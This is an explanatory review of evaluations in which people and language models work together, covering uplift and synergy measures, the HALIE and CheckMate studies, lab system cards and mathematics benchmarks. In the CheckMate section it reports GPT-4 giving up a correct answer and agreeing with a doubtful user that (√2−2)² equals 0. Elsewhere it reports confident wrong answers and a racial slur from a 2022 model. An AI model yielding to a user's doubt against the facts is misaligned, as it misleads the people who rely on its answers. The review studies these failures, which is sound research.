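# Evaluating people and AI models together: interactive evaluation frameworks and their use by AI labs

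## What it means to evaluate a person and a model together

AI evaluation is the systematic testing of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Most evaluations test the system alone. An evaluator gives tasks to a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, which produces text in reply to text) and scores its replies. An interactive evaluation adds a person, or a stand-in for one, who exchanges messages or actions with the model and so affects the result. Some interactive evaluations score what one person and one AI system, called a human-AI pair, achieve together. Researchers have built such tests since about 2020, for tasks including crossword puzzles, university mathematics and medical advice. The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, mostly publish results for the model alone.

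### What a static benchmark leaves out

Models are usually evaluated with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that the model completes with no person taking part. One of the most widely used has been Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A script sends the model each full question with its four answer options, often after five solved examples, and prompts it to reply with a single letter. The score is the percentage of replies that match the answer key. Anyone can run the same test on another model. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, note that OpenAI, Google and Meta had reported MMLU results for every language model they released. Newer benchmarks set much longer tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, but the model still gets the complete assignment at the start and nobody interrupts it.

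People rarely give a model a complete task. When Chang and colleagues gave people MMLU questions to solve with a chatbot, only 34% of the conversations ran the way the benchmark does, with the user restating the question almost exactly, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. Small differences in wording can also greatly change a model's answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford trial, describes two participants who sent a chatbot very similar accounts of a bleed around the brain. One got the advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice, to seek emergency care. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

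Whether people notice a model's errors is harder to establish. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 63% of them as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The 79% figure probably overstates how often people miss failures, because most of the conversations contained a single user message, and someone who leaves after one message never responds to the model's answer. Among longer conversations the share fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also substituted answers from newer models and found far fewer failures. Most were still invisible, but this test used only single messages, so it has the same weakness.

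The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), a study of 9,830 longer conversations with the company's model Claude, found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude had produced a document, a program or something similar. Some of those users may have checked elsewhere, for instance by running the code.

A conversation with a model ends when the person stops, unlike a benchmark run, which ends once the script has collected its answers. The most common pattern among the failures that Potts and Sudhof catalogued was an abrupt, unexplained exit. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) formally describes an interaction as a cycle in which the user acts and the system updates what it shows, repeated until the user takes an action that ends it. Researchers can use the recorded sequence, called an interaction trace, to find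 where a conversation went wrong. Some behaviour appears only over many turns, which is one of the objections to single-turn benchmarks in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026).

These omissions matter for choosing between models because involving people doesn't lower every model's score by the same number of points. Chang and colleagues found that a wide gap between two models narrowed sharply once people were asking the questions.

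### Three scores and two subtractions

Measuring a pair fully takes three numbers from the same set of tasks. The human-alone score (H) is what people achieve without the model. The AI-alone score (A) is what the model achieves without a person, and the pair score (P) is what they achieve together. Two differences follow:

- uplift = P − H
- synergy = P − the larger of H and A

In an invented example, an accounting firm writes 100 tax questions. Its staff alone answer 50% correctly, a model alone answers 80% correctly, and staff working with the model answer 70% correctly. Uplift is 70 − 50 = 20 points, and synergy is 70 − 80 = −10 points.

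If the law requires an accountant to work through and sign every answer, the firm can't use the model's 80% alone, so 20 more right answers in every hundred is a success. The same result is a failure if the firm may send out the model's answers unread, because involving the staff led to ten fewer right answers in every hundred than the model gets alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that uplift, which they call human augmentation, is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. But most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems are assuming synergy, since otherwise they would use the better of the two alone.

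The two measures can also rank real results in opposite orders. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%, which gives an uplift of 14 points and a synergy of −4. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%, so uplift was lower, at 9 points, but synergy was higher, also at 9. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

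That pattern held across the 370 comparisons they pooled from 106 experiments. They report results in Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that studies with different measures can be averaged together. Average uplift was 0.64 and average synergy was −0.23. Synergy was 0.46 where people alone beat the AI and −0.54 where the AI alone was better. They left out tasks that the person, the AI or both cannot do alone, which may be where a pair has most to offer.

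The experiments in that analysis mostly predate today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data, and got similar results, 0.53 for uplift and −0.35 for synergy. The synergy figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The other experiments did not report how the AI did alone, so we can't tell whether the pair did better than the AI would have done by itself. Stronger models also leave less room for synergy. If a model scores 98% alone, synergy cannot exceed two percentage points.

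Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, call "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find no gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. In AI safety, "uplift" often refers more narrowly to the help a model might give someone trying to build a weapon. The effect is calculated by the same subtraction in each case, and the result can be zero or negative.

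### Making the comparison fair

The subtraction means little unless the people measured for H are similar to those measured for P. People who choose to use AI may be more motivated than those who don't, or worse at the task. A randomised controlled trial addresses this by randomly assigning people to work with the AI (the treatment group) or without it (the control group), so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three models or to a control group.

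Even when people are assigned to groups at random, working "alone" can mean different things. The control group in that trial could use anything they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Trials of dangerous uses often give the control group basic internet access too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines increasingly include AI output, so members of a control group may get some AI help without looking for it. In such trials, H is the score of a person with ordinary tools, and uplift is the improvement from adding the model to those tools.

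The AI-alone score also depends on how the evaluator tests the model. A model that must reply with one letter can score very differently from the same model writing out its reasoning, and Chang and colleagues tested both. When the AI alone outscores the person alone, the two together show synergy only if they beat whichever AI-alone score the evaluator chose.

### Four roles for the person

Many interactive evaluations produce none of these scores, because the person is not completing a task with the model's help.

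A partner uses the model to get something done. Lee and colleagues' HALIE framework had people work with language models on five tasks, and CheckMate had mathematicians rate an AI assistant as they used it. People are also partners in ChatBench, the Oxford medical trial, and a trial in which METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had software developers work with and without AI tools. Uplift trials, which test whether a model helps people do dangerous things, belong in this group because their participants work with the model, whatever the goal. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse evaluations as in essence evaluations of a human-AI team.

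A person can take part in an evaluation as the model's adversary. On Dynabench, a platform for human-and-model-in-the-loop data collection, people write examples while interacting with a live model, usually to make it fail, and the examples become a dataset. In red-teaming, testers play the same role by trying to draw harmful output from a model.

A judge compares or grades what models produce. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models.

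The fourth role is the simulated user, a language model instructed to play the person. In ChatBench, the model is told that it is a human trying to answer a particular question with an AI system's help. It writes a first message and then, after each reply, either another message or a final answer. Another test, tau-bench, uses a simulated user as the customer of a shop or an airline. Simulated users are far cheaper than people, but they do not always behave like them. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) reports that people describe a visual layout bit by bit, while most models in the same position describe all of it in their first message.

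| Role | What happens | Cases | Score for the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | A person uses the model to complete a task | HALIE, CheckMate, ChatBench, the Oxford medical trial, METR's developer trial, uplift trials | Yes, except that CheckMate mainly collects ratings |
| Adversary | A person tries to make the model fail | Dynabench | No |
| Judge | A person votes on models' answers | Chatbot Arena | No |
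| Simulated user | A language model plays the person | tau-bench, the simulators in ChatBench and the Oxford medical trial | An estimate at best |

Dynabench and Chatbot Arena are interactive because every result depends on what people type and choose, but neither measures what a person and a model achieve together. A Dynabench contributor succeeds when the model fails. A Chatbot Arena voter may have no task to finish. Potts and Sudhof observe that people acting as evaluators have very different conversations from people who want help.

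Kulveit and colleagues would use static benchmarks for quick screening, then stand-ins for people during development, and real participants once the system is close to release.

### System cards and what counts as standard

The main evidence of whether labs evaluate people and models together is in their system cards, the documents they publish with a model to report its capability and safety evaluations. Some labs call these model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, safeguards against harmful requests, the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. The capabilities chapter consists largely of results on named benchmarks, such as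 SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0. People take part in some of the tests elsewhere in the card, including a set of "human-run evaluations" of chemical and biological risk.

The cards come out with each major model and follow a similar plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 both open with the same kind of area-by-area summary. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card, and that OpenAI and Google have similar practices.

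An evaluation counts here as standard in lab reporting when it appears in release after release, with measures similar enough that readers can compare one model's results with the next's. A single study does not qualify, however large or careful it is. Anthropic published the AI Fluency Index as a separate education report and described it as a baseline for tracking how people's habits change. The index would become standard only if later releases included the same measurements.

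## HALIE: five tasks done by people with language models

HALIE, short for Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation, is a framework for measuring how well people get things done with a language model. Lee and colleagues, nearly all of them at Stanford University, released it in December 2022 along with a study of five tasks. They concluded that the model that scores best on its own is not always the one that works best with people, though some of the evidence for this is thin.

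Mina Lee, who led the project, started with writing tools. In the interview *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions*, Lee recalls being dissatisfied with apps that promised, without concrete evidence, to make people write ten times faster. Lee first built CoAuthor, a dataset of recorded writing sessions with a language model. Lee (2023) explains in *Designing and evaluating language models for human interaction* that HALIE extended the approach to tasks beyond writing.

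### The system around the model

People use a language model as part of what Lee and colleagues call a system, which has three parts: the model, the user interface (the boxes and buttons on the screen), and the system logic (the code that turns a user's clicks and typing into requests to the model). Two products that run on the same model can suit people differently because their interfaces and system logic differ.

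HALIE describes a session in terms of states and actions, which Lee and colleagues borrowed from Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The state at time t, written s(t), is everything the system needs to know at that moment. Mostly this is the text on the screen, but it can include hidden information such as earlier conversations. An action, a(t), is something the user does, such as pressing a key or clicking "send". A transition function takes the current state and action and gives the next state:

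s(t+1) = Transition(s(t), a(t))

If the user is only typing, the new state is the old one with different text in the box. If the user answers a survey question, the system stores the answer. When the action calls for the model, three functions run in order:

1. CreatePrompt builds the text that will go to the model.
2. QueryLM sends that text to the model and collects one or more replies, called completions.
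3. ShowCompletions puts the completions on the screen, which produces the new state.

This repeats until the user ends the session. Written out, the interaction trace is a list of state-action pairs, [(s1, a1), (s2, a2), ...].

One of the study's quiz questions asked what percentage of people had believed, before Richard Nixon resigned, that he should be removed from office, and gave four options. At the start, the state consists of the question, the options and an empty box. Suppose a person types "Nixon approval rating after watergate" and clicks "generate". In the quiz, CreatePrompt copies only what the person typed, so the prompt doesn't include the question or the options. QueryLM returns a short passage and ShowCompletions displays it. The person can then pick an answer, or reword the query and try again. The trace contains every query and the final answer.

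Each of the three functions involves choices that can change the result. In the summarisation task, CreatePrompt included all the summaries the person had already corrected, so that the model could pick up their preferences. QueryLM has a temperature setting, which controls how varied the completions are. Lee and colleagues set it low for summaries and high for conversation and metaphors. ShowCompletions displayed one reply at a time in the quiz but five suggestions at once in the metaphor task. All four models got the same settings within each task. Lee and colleagues expect that other prompts and settings could have led to different outcomes, so the results reflect these particular systems as much as the models inside them.

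### Eight kinds of measurement

A Markov decision process normally comes with a single reward to maximise. HALIE has no such number. Lee and colleagues sort their measurements by three either-or choices:

- **Target:** the final output, or the process that led to it.
- **Perspective:** a third party's view, or the first-person view of the user. Automatic scoring counts as third-party.
- **Criterion:** quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment.

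Three choices with two options each make eight combinations. A static benchmark covers one, the quality of the output as a third party judges it. The table gives an example of each from the study.

| Target | Perspective | Quality | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Third party | Share of quiz answers that are correct (the static benchmark's cell) | How interesting outside raters find a metaphor |
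| Output | First person | How fluent the user finds the model's replies | How satisfied the user is with the metaphors they wrote |
| Process | Third party | Number of queries per quiz question | Number of queries during a crossword |
| Process | First person | How helpful the user finds the model | How much the user enjoys working with it |

Lee and colleagues count queries in both the quiz and the crossword. In the quiz they treat more queries as more effort, which is bad, but in the crossword they treat them as a sign that the person wants to keep using the model, which is good. The crossword interpretation is reasonable for someone doing a puzzle for fun, but a person who is stuck will also send a lot of queries, and the count alone doesn't show which is happening. This is one reason to collect survey answers alongside the traces.

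HALIE assumes one user and one model. Lee and colleagues exclude evaluations where people only read and rate a model's output, which they call human evaluation, because the raters have no influence on what the model writes. They also say the framework may not apply when another language model does the judging.

### Four models from 2022

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces with four models. OpenAI's TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were instruction-tuned, meaning OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions. OpenAI's Davinci and AI21 Labs' Jumbo had no such training and tended to continue whatever text they received. The researchers left out some other models because they were too slow, in one case about 50 times slower than Davinci. The four tested models are long obsolete, so their scores are useful now only as evidence about how to measure models.

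The participants were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, at a rate of about $18 an hour. These were the results for the two largest tasks:

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: correct answers with the model | 69% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| Quiz: queries per question | 1.78 | 2.57 | 2.66 | 2.32 |
| Quiz: helpfulness rating (out of 5) | 4.60 | 3.84 | 3.52 | 3.26 |
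| Crossword: correct letters | 63% | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Crossword: helpfulness rating (out of 5) | 3.14 | 2.27 | 1.92 | 2.20 |

### The quiz

The quiz used 30 MMLU questions, six from each of five subjects: global facts, nutrition, US foreign policy, college chemistry and a miscellaneous category. Each of 342 people answered ten of them, five with help from one model and five alone. Lee and colleagues told people not to use search engines and warned anyone who switched browser tabs. When a model was available, people queried it 86% of the time.

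People who used TextDavinci got the most answers right and needed the fewest queries. The accuracy differences among the other three models were not statistically significant.

As the quiz went on, people also asked fewer direct questions and more often included the answer options in their prompts. One person using Davinci found that "cancer is caused by..." worked better than "what causes cancer?", which makes sense for a model that continues text. A static benchmark uses fixed wording, so it can't measure this kind of learning.

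Because everyone answered some questions alone, the quiz can also show uplift. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues estimate that the four groups, in the order of the table, would have scored 54, 47, 46 and 49% without a model. They take this as a sign of possible sample bias, meaning that the people given TextDavinci may have been better at the quiz to begin with. But their estimate with a model is exactly 8 points higher in every group, which suggests that the calculation used the same uplift for all four models. If so, some of TextDavinci's extra help would have been counted as its users' ability.

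Other figures in the same appendix support this reading. Over all questions, with and without help, the four groups averaged 58, 51, 49 and 52%. People used a model on a little under half of the questions, so these averages imply that every group scored roughly 50% alone. If so, TextDavinci raised scores by about 20 points on the questions where people used it, and the other three models made almost no difference.

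People with a model generally did better than the model alone, except on US foreign policy, where TextDavinci and Davinci both scored higher without a person. The model-alone score came from making the model reply with a single letter. Chang and colleagues added a stronger baseline when they repeated the task with 396 questions.

### Two reversals

In the quiz's two best-known results, the models' ranking changed when people used them. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage had the lowest score of the four models alone, but people who used it tied for the highest score with those who used TextDavinci. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues speculate that people used the models to look up relevant facts, which is a different skill from answering the question directly.

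That may be right, but each subject had only six questions, so each question was worth almost 17 percentage points. The researchers ran the models alone at a temperature of zero, which gave one fixed answer per question. One lucky answer could move a model from last place to the middle of the ranking. The scores with people are steadier because they average roughly 85 answers per model in each subject, but that is still a small number for distinguishing models with similar scores.

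Lee and colleagues write that these reversals are "in the minority". TextDavinci, the large instruction-tuned model most people would have expected to do best, did best with users in both the quiz and the crossword. Someone who chose it without running a study with people would usually have chosen well. The reversals are better evidence that a ranking can change than that rankings change often.

### Crosswords

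In the crossword task, 350 people each spent about half an hour on one of five puzzles, with a model available in a chat window as an "AI Teammate". The window displayed the whole conversation, but the model received only the latest message. Everyone had a model, so the study can compare models but can't show whether any of them helped people do better than they would have alone.

Lee and colleagues' main finding was that people sometimes overestimated how helpful a model was. Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles but got significantly more letters right with it on only one. On another puzzle, people did worse with the two instruction-tuned models than with the other two. Lee and colleagues suggest that these models gave wrong answers in fluent, confident language. TextBabbage's answer to one person, for example, was that the United States had won the 2018 World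 Cup.

These puzzle-by-puzzle comparisons involve only 17 or 18 people per model. Across all the puzzles, TextDavinci's users filled in the most letters correctly, so people were right about which model was best. But people found TextBabbage more fluent and easier to use than Davinci or Jumbo, even though they filled in fewer letters correctly with it. However, the only significant difference in accuracy was between TextBabbage and TextDavinci.

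In the crossword task, the models also produced offensive text, although players were trying to finish a puzzle rather than elicit such failures as red-teamers do. Lee and colleagues counted 28 instances across the four models. When one player asked what a young pigeon is called, TextBabbage replied with a racial slur. Players often typed bare keywords in the style of a clue, and the researchers suspect that such fragments resemble the more toxic parts of the models' training data.

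### Conversation, summaries and metaphors

For the dialogue task, 189 people chatted with a model about everyday situations, such as losing their keys, and then judged its individual replies. TextDavinci came first on most measures, including whether its replies made sense and sounded human. Davinci had the highest share of replies that were specific to what the person had said, at 92%, compared with 83% for TextDavinci. When told "I have a cat", TextDavinci produced five versions of the same question about the cat's name.

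In both cases, people marked 91% of replies as not putting them off talking to the model again. Lee and colleagues take the tie to mean that people may value specific replies enough to overlook other faults. The tie is weak evidence for this, because all four models scored between 87% and 91% on this measure. People also rated after the conversation whether they would talk to the chatbot again. TextDavinci averaged 4.09 out of 5, against 3.80 for the other model, but that difference wasn't significant either.

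In the summarisation task, 39 people corrected summaries that the models had written of news articles. They changed TextDavinci's summaries the least, by about 12 words each compared with 16 for TextBabbage, and rated TextDavinci the most helpful. Other raters, who had not used the models, judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage had copied much longer passages from the articles, which makes a summary accurate but not necessarily good.

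Users and outsiders seem to have agreed about which summaries were accurate, although Lee and colleagues present the results as a disagreement between them. In the appendix, users also rated TextBabbage highest for consistency, at 75% against 56%. The difference was in how much rewriting people thought the summaries needed, which was recorded only in the traces.

In the metaphor task, the smallest of the five, 32 people had ten minutes to write sentences based on a metaphor such as "time is money". They worked fastest with Davinci and accepted 71% of its suggestions, compared with 51% of TextDavinci's. Outside raters liked the Davinci sentences best, while the writers rated TextDavinci slightly more helpful, but none of the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

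### What became of HALIE

Lee and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, after ChatGPT had made conversation the normal way to use a language model. In the final version, they speculate that developers' new focus on chat may have partly closed the gap between how models perform alone and with people, but they did not rerun the tasks to test this.

In October 2023, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) published replays of HALIE's quiz and crossword traces with a commentary. Some of the examples show details that a score would hide. Jumbo's rambling output led one player to the correct answer, "strudel", while the more fluent models suggested that a cherry brandy was a pastry. Other players learned to ask the same question several times and to distrust a model that changed its answer. The commentary also questions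 whether MMLU suits this kind of test, since some of its questions open with phrases such as "As of" and a year, which confused people.

Several of the wrong answers in the traces came up again when the researchers tried ChatGPT and Llama 2, a model from Meta. The newer models therefore shared some of the old faults, but the check involved no participants, so it can't show whether people would still have been misled.

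The clearest reuse of HALIE is *IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which took 3,641 of HALIE's quiz interactions and had language models play the users, asking the questions and then rating the help they received. The simulated users' ratings correlated fairly well with those of real people, at about 0.6 when GPT-4 played the user. Their quiz results were much less realistic. With TextBabbage's help, the simulated GPT-4 users got 83% of answers right, compared with 52% for real people, presumably because GPT-4 already knew many of the answers.

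Li and colleagues then scored five newer models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2, on 1,000 questions from other datasets. They estimated that the same evaluation would have cost $5,000 with human participants. Their results are the closest thing to a HALIE leaderboard for later models, but the evaluation falls outside HALIE as Lee and colleagues defined it because no person takes part.

Other papers mostly cite HALIE as an example. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) summarises its three dimensions, then adds that a general benchmark for interaction between people and models remains "largely unexplored". *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists it among newer evaluation methods. Lee and colleagues released the code for the quiz and crossword interfaces so that others could run the tasks, but no published study seems to have used them to test a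 later model with people. The ChatBench study comes closest, but it used its own interface with newer models.

The tasks would have fit naturally in HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022), a large collection of tests that the same Stanford centre had released a month before HALIE. Several researchers worked on both, but Lee and colleagues cite HELM as an example of non-interactive evaluation. The HELM paper encourages research on "new modes of interaction that empower humans" only briefly, while discussing ways of adapting models to tasks. When the centre later added human evaluators in *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), they rated how well models followed instructions. HALIE's definitions count rating finished replies as human evaluation but not as interaction.

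No frontier lab appears to have reported HALIE results for one of its models, although OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave the researchers credits to run the original study. In May 2026, Ding and Tan wrote in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* that the dominant evaluation practices still centred on overall measures such as accuracy and fluency.

Lee and colleagues paid participants $5 for a quiz and $10 for a crossword session. Testing one more model on both tasks with the same number of people would cost about $1,300 plus the marketplace's fees, so the cost of participants is unlikely to have stopped a lab from doing it.

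## CheckMate: mathematicians rating an AI assistant as they use it

CheckMate is a web platform on which a person works through a problem with a language model and then rates each of the model's replies. Its designers, most of them at the University of Cambridge, followed HALIE in recording the whole interaction trace and added the ratings. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the platform to study how mathematicians proved undergraduate theorems with three OpenAI models. They published the final version under the same title in *PNAS* in 2024.

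The researchers chose mathematics partly because a proof is either right or wrong, yet is hard to grade automatically because people write proofs mostly in ordinary language.

### How a session runs

The participant picks one of six topics, such as number theory or topology, and receives a theorem to prove. The theorems came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, from which Collins and colleagues took nine per topic, 54 in all. One asks for a proof that the arithmetic mean of some positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. The session then goes as follows:

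1. The participant says how likely they would be to solve the problem alone, from 0 to 6.
2. They chat with an unnamed model for up to 20 exchanges. The model doesn't see the theorem unless the participant types it in.
3. They go back over the conversation and rate every reply for correctness and helpfulness.
4. They do the same with two more models, on a new theorem each time.
5. They rank the three models as assistants, with ties allowed, still without knowing which is which.

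| Score | Mathematical correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mathematical content | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Completely wrong or nonsensical | Very harmful |
| 2 | Multiple critical errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | One critical error or several small ones | Unlikely to help or hurt |
| 4 | Minor errors, mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
| 5 | One or two minor errors, almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
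| 6 | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

For helpfulness, participants rated how much each reply would help "someone" solve the problem. Those who already knew the solution had to imagine an undergraduate seeing the problem for the first time, so many of the ratings are a mathematician's guess about what would help a student.

### Who took part

The study ran for two and a half weeks in April 2023. Collins and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through a Cambridge mathematics mailing list, a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, and their own contacts. The volunteers ranged from undergraduates to professors and included some machine-learning students who may not have had a mathematics degree. The researchers received 25 entries, but they kept no identifiers for privacy reasons, so the same person may have submitted more than one.

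The models were InstructGPT, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4, which was then a few weeks old. An average entry covered 3.1 problems, or about one round of the three models. Participants complained that the site was slow, and the researchers suspect that the waiting discouraged people from doing more. The resulting dataset, MathConverse, contains 261 interactions, each a query and the model's reply, from about 78 conversations.

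GPT-4 came first most often, and nobody ranked it as the worst assistant. Five of the 15 complete rankings contained a tie.

### Wrong but helpful, correct but useless

Ratings of correctness and helpfulness mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The true link may be somewhat weaker, because the same person gave both ratings on the same screen and may have let one influence the other.

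The exceptions are more informative. One GPT-4 reply scored 2 for correctness, meaning multiple critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness. The errors were real, but the reply had the structure of a correct proof and brought in the rank-nullity theorem. This theorem is about linear maps, which turn vectors into other vectors. The rank is the dimension of the set of outputs, the nullity is the dimension of the set of inputs that the map sends to zero, and the two always add up to the dimension of the input space:

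rank + nullity = dimension of the input space

For example, projecting three-dimensional space straight down onto the floor gives outputs that fill a plane (rank 2) and sends a vertical line to zero (nullity 1), and 2 + 1 = 3, the dimension of the original space. A student who learns from the reply that the rank-nullity theorem is the right tool can look it up and write the proof, even though an evaluator grading the reply as a finished proof would have failed it.

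The rating of 4 depends on who is reading. This rater had seen the errors, but a student who missed them might have copied out the proof, and then the same reply would have done harm.

Other replies were fully correct but of little use. One person working on a polynomial problem asked how to find "such polynomial". GPT-4 replied with a four-step guide to finding polynomials in general and asked for more information. Collins and colleagues classify this as verbosity, though a shorter version of the same advice would not have helped much.

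In MathConverse, a high correctness rating from a participant who struggled with the problem means only that they noticed no error. Some participants who doubted that they could solve a problem alone gave wrong replies a 6 for correctness. William Hart, a number theorist and one of the paper's authors, went through several of these replies. In one, the model gave the degree of a polynomial as n when it was clearly n + 1. Another participant recalled accepting a false bound from a model and noticing the mistake only in the final review of the conversation.

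### What people asked, and when they gave up

The researchers sorted the queries into ten types. More than 90% of opening queries fell into four of these types: a request for a definition, a general question about the mathematics, the whole problem pasted in, or a request for help with a single step. People with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often broke it up.

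After the first reply, people asked what a symbol meant or why a step was necessary, requested an example, or corrected a mistake, sometimes indirectly ("But a contraction is not a homeomorphism?"). Static benchmarks test almost none of this. The models did well on definitions but badly on corrections.

Sometimes the user pointed out an error, the model apologised, and its next answer repeated the error. This could go on for several turns. Collins and colleagues call these "frustration cycles", and they usually ended when the user seemed to get bored. Ratings tended to fall as conversations went on.

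People mostly stopped when both ratings were above 4 or both were below 2, so the model had either solved the problem or was hopeless. About a month later, some participants explained why they had stopped. One sensed that the model wasn't going to improve. Another had given each model three queries, to be fair, and a third had seen enough to judge what the model could do. The last two were stopping as evaluators, whereas a student stuck on a proof has no reason to give every model the same number of turns. The length of these conversations is therefore a poor guide to how much help people need.

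### Three experts question GPT-4

Ratings show that a reply was bad but not what went wrong, so three of the paper's authors, Hart, Wenda Li and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, questioned GPT-4 at length without using the rating scales.

Hart asked it to show that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no integer solutions when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 began well. It saw that a must be odd, wrote a as 2k + 1, expanded the power, and noticed that all but the first two terms are divisible by 4. Then it wrote

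1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ

The left-hand side is the expansion of aⁿ, so GPT-4 had lost the extra 1 in the original equation. Hart asked for the proof many more times. The strategy was good each time, but a different algebra mistake always ruined the proof. Hart concluded that high-school algebra was often a bigger obstacle for the model than the depth of the mathematics.

Li altered known problems to see whether GPT-4 had merely memorised the solutions. GPT-4 coped well when Li loosened an assumption or substituted particular numbers. But when Li asked "are you sure" that (√2 − 2)² is greater than 0, GPT-4 apologised and said that it equals 0. Its earlier answer had been right, since the value is about 0.34. Li suspects that training on human feedback had taught the model to assume that a doubtful user is correct. Users are most likely to trigger this fault when they are unsure of the answer, and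 benchmarks can't detect it unless they include follow-up messages that question the model's answers.

Gowers asked GPT-4 for mathematical objects with odd combinations of properties unlikely to appear in any textbook, then adjusted the questions until it failed. GPT-4 tended to name an example first and justify it afterwards, and the justification often had flaws that a trained mathematician would spot at once.

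These sessions give the paper's best account of why the models failed. They are also the hardest part to repeat on a new model, because they depended so much on what each expert thought to ask next.

### What the ratings cannot show

CheckMate measures how much help people think they are getting. Collins and colleagues do not report scores for finished proofs, and no participant worked without a model, so the study can't measure uplift or synergy.

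Mathematicians who work with much newer models still mostly report how much they think the models helped. *The stability conjecture for the Bernoulli problem in dimension four* (2026) describes a proof that reached a preliminary draft after more than a year of traditional work. Its authors expected to need at least another year, but finished in three to four months after bringing in AI models. They call this a threefold acceleration. That may be right, but they are comparing the time taken with their own forecast for an unfinished proof, and such forecasts are often wrong.

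The sample is also too small for fine comparisons. In algebra, InstructGPT had the highest average correctness rating of the three models, at 5.0 compared with 3.7 for GPT-4, but its average comes from only two problems and GPT-4's from three. Each participant also had a different theorem for each model, so a model could score higher because it was given an easier theorem. Collins and colleagues say they did not intend a definitive ranking. They suggest recruiting students who haven't already solved the problems and sending the traces to outside raters.

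The CheckMate researchers released their code with a guide to changing the tasks, rating scales and models, but no frontier lab appears to have published CheckMate ratings for a model.

### Mathematics benchmarks without mathematicians

Labs report how well their models do mathematics without human help. A leading test is FrontierMath, a set of 338 original problems from the research group Epoch AI, in which Tier 4 is the hardest level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem in the set would take a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest would take days.

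In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. By the summer, its successor Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 97.6% for that model. Some of the rise may come from Epoch AI's correction of errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June, but most of it must come from better models, so Hart's complaint about high-school algebra no longer applies.

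The same announcement includes OpenAI's proof, made with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The previous best figure was 240. The announcement reports no results for mathematicians working with the model.

Benchmark builders have also turned to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of them, and mathematicians advise on how significant each solution would be. People still take part in the evaluation, but they judge the problems instead of using the model.

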